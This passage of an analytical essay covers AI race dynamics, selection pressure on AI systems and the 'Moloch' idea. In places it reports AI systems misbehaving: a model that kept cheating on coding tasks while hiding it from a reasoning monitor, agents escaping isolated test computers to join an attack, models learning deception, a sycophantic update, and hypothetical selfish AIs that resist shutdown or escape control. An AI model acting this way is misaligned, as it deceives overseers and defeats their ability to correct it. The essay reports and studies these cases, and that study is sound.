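Information makes the two-team race more dangerous. If each team learns its own skill, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33%, because weak teams take risks to compensate for low skill. If both teams know both skills, the chance rises to 42%. In that case, a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety level to match its lead. For example, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3.

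There are two exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, a race can be safer if every team's skill is public than if teams know only their own. When teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the best of many teams is rarely weak enough to take risks. In the model, each team chooses its safety only once, so no team can reward a rival's caution or punish its recklessness.

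### Races in which companies copy one another

*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, studies races in which companies copy whichever rivals do better. It compares safe companies with unsafe ones that are faster but may lose everything in a disaster.

Suppose the prize matters far more than any other income, and unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two safe companies share the prize, so each gets half a prize in the time a safe race takes. Without a disaster, two unsafe companies would each get three-quarters of a prize in the same time, so safety is better for both only if the risk of disaster is above 33%. But an unsafe company always beats a safe one to the prize, and without a disaster it would get 1.5 prizes in that time. Being unsafe against a safe rival is therefore better unless the risk is above 67%.

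When the risk is between 33% and 67%, the companies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67%, they are in a stag hunt. If half the companies are safe at first, safety spreads only when the risk is above about 78%. Below 33%, both companies gain by being unsafe, so strict safety rules would slow them down without making them better off. That conclusion leaves out people outside the race, who might suffer from a disaster without sharing the prize.

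In later work, people play such races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han in which a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each one that follows. A company that makes more unsafe moves has a higher risk of losing everything at the end.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which suggests that many people cooperate conditionally, taking care if the other side does. But in the Domingos and Han game, a disaster ruins only the company that took the risks, so the experiment can't show how people would behave if one company's mistake could ruin everybody.

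### A trust dilemma between states

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. They accept two assumptions common among people who favour racing, but argue that these make racing a bad idea. The assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive.

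An AI that could defeat a superpower's army could also destroy its own country if it escaped control. A rival that saw a project to build one coming might attack before it was finished. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to take over their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that neither built superintelligence. They call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt.

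In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the best choice if the other state has more than a one in nine chance of holding back too, so inspections don't need to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman expect the huge data centres needed for such a project to be hard to hide, although they admit that this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many sites.

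The payoff of 2 for racing alone is the weakest assumption. A government that expected to control its AI and keep its democracy might value racing alone at 12, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman show that a government can't consistently believe that superintelligence is both powerful enough to win wars and harmless if it escapes. But a government could consistently believe that superintelligence is that powerful and that its own engineers will control it.

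Even a government that puts survival first might race if it distrusts its rival. In another example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds, but it would hold back if it thought the chance of China building was only 5%.

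*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster has to be to change which game the states are playing. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of disaster if the racer wins, while a state that pauses makes its AI completely safe but is more likely to lose. The table gives the harm from a disaster as a multiple of the value of winning safely, for two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible.

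| Game | If the loser gets nothing | If the loser gets 30% of what the winner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Below 1.6 | Below 0.8 |
| Stag hunt | 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.8 to 5.9 |
| Pausing is best whatever the rival does | Above 8.9 | Above 5.9 |

If one state is ahead, the two may want different things. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused, and the loser gets nothing. If the loss from a disaster is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of a safe win, the leader does best to pause even if its rival races, and the rival does best to race even if the leader pauses. Reassuring the rival wouldn't stop it from racing, because it races to catch up, not out of fear that the leader will race.

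Roussel and colleagues think governments are starting to take the harm a disaster would cause more seriously, citing opinion polls, safety summits and new AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence about which row of the table describes a government, since one that funds a safety institute may still think winning is worth the risk. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

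RAND, an American research organisation, has published similar models. Roussel and colleagues note that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, covers both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, with the game depending partly on what states believe about the costs and when the technology will arrive. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that adding the risk of catastrophe to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

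### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a different way to restrain a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. No state would try, because each would expect this response. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

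When one state is building the AI and a rival may attack to stop it, the game is closest to chicken. The builder wants its rival to let it finish, and the rival wants it to stop. The worst outcome for both is that the builder keeps going, the rival attacks and the attack leads to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

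As in other games of chicken, each side gains by committing first. A state could bury its data centres or scatter them so widely that an attack would fail, which would give its rival a reason to attack early. The threat of attack also has to be clear. Launching a nuclear missile obviously crosses a line, but a data centre training a dangerous AI may look much like one training a commercial chatbot. If the two sides disagree about where the line is, one may cross it without expecting an attack.

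The scheme has one advantage over a treaty, which is that it doesn't rely on anyone's promise. It could also give rivals time to negotiate. But it prevents a race only if threatened states would rather risk a war than lose, and if the state they threaten in return believes they would.

### How talk of a race can start one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to beat the United States to superintelligence. He thinks American talk of such a race could help create it.

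Whether talk can do this depends on the game. It makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt, a state that hears every day that its rival is racing may stop trusting it and start racing too. In the earlier table, with a 50% risk, a drop in the state's confidence in its rival from 70% to 60% would be enough. Talk can also change the game by persuading leaders that the winner will rule the world, which makes winning look more valuable and losing look worse.

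Some Chinese companies do say they want superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has announced a plan to work towards it, with investments of more than $53 billion. American supporters of racing cite this as a reason not to stop. But a company's ambitions don't show what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered a verifiable pause.

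### Slowing down where rivals can see it

Real developers can watch one another and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. Each advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low relative to the profits from advancing, each firm keeps advancing regardless of what the other does. When the risk is relatively high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does.

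If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop before the race goes beyond a certain point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will see this and have a reason to stop too. If the firms learn this too slowly, both may race until disaster. In a simplified version where each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, even two sensible firms race until disaster if that suspicion is strong enough.

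With moderate trust, better monitoring can make an early stop less likely. Each firm would like the other to stop first, so a firm that expects to find out soon what its rival has done may wait instead of stopping immediately. Very fast monitoring, however, makes an early stop possible again.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger begins when the most advanced AI gets ahead of what safety researchers can handle. If the danger is low, firms race. If it is high, waiting for safety research to catch up can be an equilibrium, but racing cannot. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Waiting is harder to sustain if firms hide their most advanced systems, because a firm can then build a large lead before its rival notices.

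This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. But in their model, teams choose once and can't respond to each other's choices, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can only cut its own safety. Firms that keep watching each other can also threaten to speed up if their rival does, which gives both a reason to hold back.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one lab could achieve by slowing down alone. In its model, three labs divide their computing power between research that makes AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. The model covers the period from an AI that can automate AI engineering to one that outperforms human scientists in every field.

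| What the labs do | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| All three follow a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| One adopts the rule's pace and the others respond | – | 57% |

When one lab slows down, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. By slowing down alone, the lab therefore achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. A voluntary pledge by all three labs wouldn't hold, because each could gain by speeding up again.

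Labs in Gan's model race because each wants to win the commercial prize and counts only a third of the danger it creates. The chance of catastrophe would be 12% without the prize, and 33% if labs still competed for it but each counted all the danger from its own research. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. Real labs keep much of their research private, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

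The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Gan assumes 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. Gan's labs also fix their research shares in advance, which helps explain why the pledge fails, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sometimes restrain each other without a government.

### What the events of 2026 show

The best test would be to see whether a developer still rushed after confirming that its rivals had slowed down. No event in 2026 provides this test, but some are more informative than others.

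In January, at the World Economic Forum, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. According to *Racing to Ruin*, he replied, "I think so." His answer fits conditional cooperation, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma would want to keep going while the others paused. But the question was hypothetical, and admitting that he would exploit everyone else's pause would have looked bad.

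Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that he too would prefer a general pause. That does little to show which game the labs are playing, because players in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt would prefer a general pause to a race. He added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". This describes a prisoner's dilemma if he meant that labs would break an agreement even if they trusted the others to keep it, but it could describe a stag hunt if he meant that nobody could check whether the others were keeping it.

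In July, more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government, in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI. Such tools would help in either game, because they could provide reassurance in a stag hunt and show whom to punish in a prisoner's dilemma. Most of the signatories presumably don't run AI companies, so the letter is weak evidence of what the companies would do.

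In September, Amodei proposed slowing AI development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all said they supported the idea, and Altman pledged to match part of the proposal. A lab willing to cooperate if its rivals did would make that kind of pledge, so this is some of the better evidence that the race is a stag hunt. The evidence would be stronger if the labs had given up something valuable and kept to that commitment after checking on one another.

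Companies might also support a slowdown without fearing disaster, because rivals in a contest for a prize all do better if they all spend less on it. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Companies that wanted less competition might argue for a slowdown in much the same words as companies that feared a catastrophe.

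OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same. That fits neither a simple prisoner's dilemma nor conditional cooperation. OpenAI may have thought that continuing was too dangerous whatever its rivals did. It may also have feared harm to itself, such as lawsuits or lost customers, in which case we can infer little from the pause about how it weighs a disaster that everyone would share. A short pause is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

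On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Companies could sign it in any of these games because signing doesn't require them to give up their place in the race.

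Gan's model suggests that the accord could still reduce the danger somewhat by increasing safety work. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would also race faster. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4%.

The US government has refused to slow down. A prisoner's dilemma would explain this, but so would a stag hunt in which the government expected China to continue. The government may also think a disaster is unlikely. If the risk in the earlier table were 1% instead of 20%, two developers that both rushed would get 59.4 each, compared with 60 if both took care. That is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a government with those beliefs would see little reason to negotiate a way out.

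## Selection pressure on AI systems and their developers

Competition between AI developers may affect what their systems are like, as well as how fast they build them. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this competition will favour selfish systems, even if many developers try to build safe ones.

He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread or survive at people's expense, whether or not it has intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand.

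### From three conditions to selfish machines

Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in success, and Hendrycks expects AI systems to have all three. Companies and armies will adapt AI systems to different jobs, with different restrictions. Developers build new systems from old ones, reuse training data and copy their rivals. People will use and copy some systems more than others.

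Hendrycks then argues that selfish systems will tend to spread faster. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only not to get caught. The second AI has more options, because it can also break the law when that helps. Or suppose one AI is easy to switch off, while a company relies on another so heavily that switching it off would stop the business. The second AI is more likely to be running a year later. He thinks many generations of AI systems could eventually pass within minutes, far too fast for people to supervise.

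He also thinks competition has already made AI less safe. IBM's programmers could inspect the rules that their chess computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess twenty years later, was stronger and could also learn Go, but it was much harder to see how it chose its moves. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that competition makes AI more selfish, since AlphaZero was no more selfish than Deep Blue.

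### Why dogs aren't wolves

Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI systems meet the three conditions. But dogs meet them too, and most dogs are gentle because breeders killed or refused to breed from those that attacked people.

The two philosophers argue that a process becomes less Darwinian the more foresight guides it. Mutations in wild animals arise whether or not they are useful, and nobody picks the survivors. AI engineers choose what to change, with some idea of what the change will do, and they decide which systems to release. GPT-5, for example, did not come about because GPT-4 outcompeted other models in the wild. Engineers can also redesign a whole system at once or borrow an idea from a rival's system.

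Boudry and Friederich therefore think domestication is a better comparison. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by this test AI systems are more domesticated than house cats, most of which choose their own mates. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred dogs to fight. But in *The Selfish Machine*, a summary for general readers, Boudry (2025) argues that even a hostile government wouldn't want a weapon that might turn on its makers.

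They don't think market competition changes this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because of regulation and because passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. The comparison is less reassuring when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. A shop that buys an AI to write its advertisements may not mind if they mislead shoppers.

Breeders can also select only for what they can observe. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI might hide its selfishness to pass its developers' tests. They reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. That is a fair answer to the worry about a scheming AI, but developers can select for appearances even when no AI is scheming, because reviewers who can't tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one will reward both.

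One experiment suggests how this could go wrong. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed that it was cheating on programming tasks. Under strong enough pressure, the model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems dangerous in one case, if the systems "went feral" and copied themselves without supervision while competing for computers and money. In the summer of 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a security test got out of their isolated computers and joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even these agents had not gone feral, because OpenAI still decided which models to train and copy.

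### Evidence on each condition

AI models that do the same job can differ a lot in traits people care about. In one test, two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, wrote social media posts about news articles. About 1.7% of Qwen's posts contained disinformation, compared with 7.8% of Llama's.

Models can also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists containing only numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those lists, and the copy came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. The effect usually disappeared when the two models had different origins, so traits are more likely to pass between related models than between rival developers' models. This is still a problem for the domestication argument, because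 a developer can't select against a trait it doesn't know it is passing on.

The success of an AI system depends on both users and developers, who don't always want the same traits. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o that August, so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers. People controlled the process throughout, as Boudry and Friederich would expect, but they disagreed about which traits to select for.

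Experiments on which traits win have had mixed results. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents competed and revised their strategies based on earlier results. When the rules allowed deception, a Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it deceived more often and more seriously. When the rules didn't mention deception, the agents came to behave as if it were allowed. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) used replicator dynamics to track three types of agent that started with equal shares of the population. Cooperative agents did well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but agents that maximized their own payoff took over in another game.

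Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, attribute such differences to selection favouring whatever the environment rewards. Suppose that in each generation, all copies of an AI agent face the same choice between finishing a task and obeying a rule. Finishing the task is the right choice in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%, and only copies that choose correctly reproduce. If every copy always finishes the task, the line dies out the first time obeying is right. The line that grows fastest has 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% obey.

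This supports the domestication argument, but it also shows how domestication can fail. If developers later train the agents in an environment that rewards only finished tasks, the agents can gradually lose their tendency to follow the rule. Brennan and colleagues have tested these ideas only on small neural networks.

### Training a model to win an audience

The best-known experiment on competition and AI behaviour is *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), in which El and Zou trained the same two models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task, they used 1,024 real products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

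For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who each explained what they thought of the messages and picked one. Rejection fine-tuning, the simpler training method, trained the model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that had produced them. The other method, text feedback, also trained it to predict what each audience member would think.

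El and Zou then had the trained models compete with the untrained ones, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages | Other harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | – |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | – |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
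| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour: 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten harm rates rose, and the simpler method had the same pattern. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by more than a quarter.

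The study's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing some figures from different experiments. It presents a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's win rate rose by 6.3 points and its misleading pitches by 5.7%. With text feedback, the increases were 5.9 points and 14.0%. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, comes from the same model and method as the gain reported beside it, but it is a rise from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%.

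Some of the changes are also tiny. Qwen's misleading sales pitches, for example, rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 13. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of by life stories, populism and misleading sales pitches still rose by almost a fifth on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

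The gain in persuasiveness is better supported. Real people shown pairs of Llama's product descriptions chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56%), very close to its win rate with the simulated audience. Real customers might be harder to mislead for long, though, because they can check claims and return goods.

The experiment shows an incentive effect, since the same model changes because its training rewards different messages. There is no population of models in which some replace others, so the experiment does not support Language Log's comment that evolutionary forces apply to AI agents "in exactly the same way" as to people. The change could be called selection among messages, since training kept the winning messages and discarded the rest.

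The experiment shows that a seller could gain by training a model this way while a rival didn't, but it doesn't show a prisoner's dilemma between developers either. If both sellers did it with the same model, each would presumably win half the customers again, and more of their pitches would be misleading. Whether the sellers would be worse off depends on things El and Zou didn't measure, such as lost trust and the cost of training.

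### The two genies

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) tests selection in a mathematical model where users can switch between AI systems, and tracks which systems spread. The model has a village with two genies, who stand for AI assistants. One genie, Westly, tries to make people feel that their wishes have come true, whether or not they have. The other, Eastly, asks questions and may change or refuse a wish that would harm the wisher or the village.

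Eastly gives its users no more private benefit than Westly does, and often less. It can win only because villagers care about harm to others, notice over time that Westly's promises were false, and tell one another. Now and then a villager compares genies with someone who uses the other one. If the other genie seems better by d, the villager switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how strongly the difference affects the choice.

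Lewis-Sandy's theorem gives three conditions under which the village tends to favour Eastly. Eastly's advantage must never shrink as more people use it. The advantage must be negative when nobody uses Eastly and positive when everyone does. And Eastly's disadvantage at any low level of use must be no larger than its advantage at the matching high level (20% is matched with 80%, for example).

Suppose β is 1 and Eastly's advantage is 3x − 1, where x is the share of villagers who use it. This meets all three conditions, and Eastly seems better once more than a third of the village uses it. In a village of 60, the chance that Eastly eventually takes over depends heavily on how many people use it at first:

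| Eastly's first users | Chance that everyone ends up with Eastly |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 150,000 |
| 20 | About 50% |
| 30 | About 99% |

The villagers face a stag hunt. Selection acts on the genies, since one gains users and the other loses them, but the same villagers remain and change their minds.

A single user has a much better chance of starting a takeover in a small village, about 4% if there are 12 people. Lewis-Sandy also assumes that the village's resources run out, so Eastly must win in time to save them. The relevant population size is the number of people whose experiences are independent, so a million users who repeat the same few stories would behave like a much smaller community.

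Even if Eastly wins, the village may not be safe. Eastly reduces the harm it measures, which may not be the harm the villagers care about, and it might ignore harm that appears only after decades. Once everyone uses Eastly, the villagers have no other genie to compare it with, so they can't switch back. Lewis-Sandy concludes that the policy that protected the village can then become a trap. The model isn't based on data, and real users could escape the trap more easily by trying a new product. But it shows why a harmless assistant may not win even when users can choose, and why the one that wins may still cause harm.

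### Companies that no longer need people

Competition could also push people out of companies and governments without making any AI system selfish. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines software that takes over more and more of companies' management. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another until they need nothing from people, and they gradually use up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and oxygen.

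Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that if one company refused to take part, another would do the same work. The mechanism is incentives if managers automate because they fear falling behind, and selection if companies that refuse go bankrupt. Critch argues that the outcome could be the same in both cases.

Paul Christiano replied that the story also needs AI systems that fail their owners. An AI that faithfully served a company's shareholders would warn them before it destroyed the air they breathe. This is a good objection to the claim that competition alone would be enough. But an owner who understood the danger could still, like a fish farmer, gain the whole profit from a factory and suffer only a tiny share of the harm. To prevent this harm, faithful AI systems would also have to help their owners reach an enforceable agreement.

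*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader argument that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them much of the influence they have by spending money or going on strike.

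Parts of this argument rely on selection. Kulveit and colleagues write that decision-makers who resist replacing people will "eventually be displaced by those who do not". If AI-run companies started with 1% of an industry and grew 20% a year faster than the others, they would have half the industry after about 25 years and 99% after about 50. Selection between states would probably be slower still, since states rarely disappear.

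Incentives could work much faster, because a manager can hand decisions to an AI within months. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI might soon replace, which would make people less useful before AI could do their work.

One part of the argument would hold even for a government that faced no competition. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If it depended on taxes from AI companies instead, it would have less reason to listen to citizens. Oil-rich states are a possible precedent, but the evidence is disputed. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over time and found no such effect.

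This also affects the domestication argument, in which Boudry and Friederich expect consumers and regulators to select for safe AI. Consumers can do that only while they have money to spend, and regulators only while governments answer to voters, so people could lose control of the selection even if no AI goes feral.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through investments or government payments while losing their say in how the economy develops. In a worse scenario, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy, and many people couldn't afford basic necessities. Whether either happens depends partly on who owns the AI companies and how governments tax them, and competition alone doesn't determine ownership or taxes.

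*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who lost their jobs might well interrupt it by striking or voting for limits. Kulveit and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. People's chance to resist therefore depends largely on how fast the change happens. If AI-run companies took 25 years to win half of the economy, voters in most democracies would have at least five national elections in which to object, but perhaps only one if managers everywhere handed over their decisions within a few years.

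## What is gained and lost by giving them one name

Most of Alexander's fourteen examples involve more than one mechanism. An asterisk in the table marks the ones that do.

| Example | Main mechanism | Second mechanism | Could the parties escape by agreeing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | – | Only with enforcement |
| Dollar auctions* | Contest for a prize | Chicken | Yes, if they settle who yields before the bidding |
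| Fish farms | Overused commons | – | Only with enforcement |
| Malthusian trap (the rats)* | Selection | Malthusian growth, overused commons | No |
| Capitalism* | Prisoner's dilemma between owners | Selection, as firms close | Only with enforcement |
| Two-income trap | Contest for rank | – | Only with enforcement |
| Agriculture* | Selection between groups | Malthusian growth | No |
| Arms races* | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt, if both sides arm only out of fear | In a stag hunt, yes, if each can check on the other |
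| Cancer | Selection | – | No |
| Race to the bottom* | Prisoner's dilemma between governments | Selection, as governments that refuse lose office | Only with enforcement |
| Education* | Signalling contest | Stag hunt over which colleges count as best | For college prestige, yes |
| Science* | Stag hunt between journals | Prisoner's dilemma between researchers, selection between laboratories | For journals, yes |
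| Government corruption* | Free-riding among taxpayers | Selection of officials at elections | Only with enforcement |
| Congress* | Prisoner's dilemma between members | Selection at elections | Only with enforcement |

"No" means either that the parties can't make agreements at all or that a voluntary pact would fail even if every member kept it, because outsiders would multiply faster. Nintil suggests that the rats could agree on limits and punish offenders. That could save the island's nuts, but only if the punishment reached every rat and the punishers left at least as many descendants as the rest.

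Some of these classifications are debatable. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* uses only two groups, prisoner's dilemmas and races to the bottom, and counts dollar auctions as prisoner's dilemmas. But a prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other prisoner does, while a bidder who knows that the other bidder will never stop does better by giving up.

The table's groupings also don't match Alexander's division between intense and mild competition. He puts Congress in the mild group, although voters regularly replace its members, and the fish farms in the intense group, although nobody in that story goes out of business for running a filter.

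### Collective action or evolution

Most readers take Moloch as a name for collective action problems. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Liv Boeree describes it as misaligned incentives acting on many competitors, usually in a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The blogger Goedecke also reads the essay's traps as prisoner's dilemmas. According to Wilberg, the fullest version of this reading is in Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, which covers standard models from prisoner's dilemmas to arms races.

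This reading fits the fish farms very well. It fits corporate subsidies less well, because the companies that receive them are happy with the result, and it doesn't fit cancer, because cells don't respond to incentives.

Another problem is that Boeree's definition of Moloch depends on how a competition turns out, so the name can't help anyone predict the outcome. She says that a ruthless competition wouldn't count as Molochian if it ended in a benevolent one-party system, because the result would be desirable.

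Wilberg argues that the essay's real subject is the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the common reading fails to explain why so many people felt they had learned something new, because it treats the essay as a vivid introduction to ideas that economists already had.

His evidence comes partly from the later parts of the essay. Alexander compares competition to a river that runs downhill until it reaches the sea, much as the share of cooperators in Wilberg's model falls to zero. Alexander also borrows a god called Gnon from the philosopher Nick Land. Gnon's four horsemen are capitalism, war, evolution and memetics (the spread of ideas), and Alexander calls these the same processes he discussed earlier. He returns to the rats and the cancer cells when he argues that competition wouldn't leave even one galaxy for other values.

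This is a persuasive account of what Alexander had in mind in those passages. Wilberg concedes that one part of the essay supports the common reading, since the only "good" restraint on competition that Alexander lists is coordination.

It is less successful as an account of the examples, even the three that Wilberg considers the best fit. In a prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators does better than a population of defectors. Making art in the rat story does not meet this condition, because the rats' average fitness rises as art disappears. Eating fewer nuts in the same story does meet it, because that leaves more for the other rats. The garment makers' case meets it if they compete by dumping dye in their shared river, but not clearly if they compete by cutting wages.

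Cancer passes only if the payoff is how fast a cell is multiplying now. Nintil objects that a cell that understood its situation would never turn cancerous, because it would die with the body. That is a good reason not to call cancer a dilemma for the cells, but it doesn't count against an evolutionary model. In such a model, a type can spread even if this eventually destroys it, because selection doesn't depend on future consequences.

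The model fits the other examples less well than these three. The two prisoners and the two countries in an arms race aren't large populations, and the fish farmers switch off their own filters instead of losing their farms to less scrupulous owners. Farming peoples did multiply faster than foragers, but farmland also supports far more people. If success means having descendants, as it does in Wilberg's model, a continent of farmers does better than a continent of foragers.

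Wilberg's model also stops too early to match Alexander's summary, in which the process continues until there is nothing left to sacrifice. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average payoff falls from 3 to 1 as defectors take over, then stays there. It can keep falling only if new ways to defect keep appearing, each with payoffs in the same order. Alexander expects technology to provide them, but that is a separate claim, and the model provides no evidence for it.

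Some readers think neither account adds much. They see the idea behind Moloch as the familiar fact that a Nash equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. One of them called this nearly trivial, although he thought the essay might be a better way to teach it. Others point out that economists already have more exact terms. Robert Frank, for example, uses "positional arms race" for competitions in which everyone spends more and the ranking stays the same, and has applied it to universities bidding for students and professors.

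They are right that the parts aren't new. But the familiar fact doesn't cover all fourteen examples either, as the artistic rats show.

### What one name makes easier to see

The name can stop people from looking for a culprit where there isn't one. A reader of Alexander wrote that the essay had fundamentally changed how they saw the world, because so much of what is wrong with it "is the fault of no one". This applies to cases as different as a lake polluted by people who don't want it polluted and a patient killed by cells that have no intentions.

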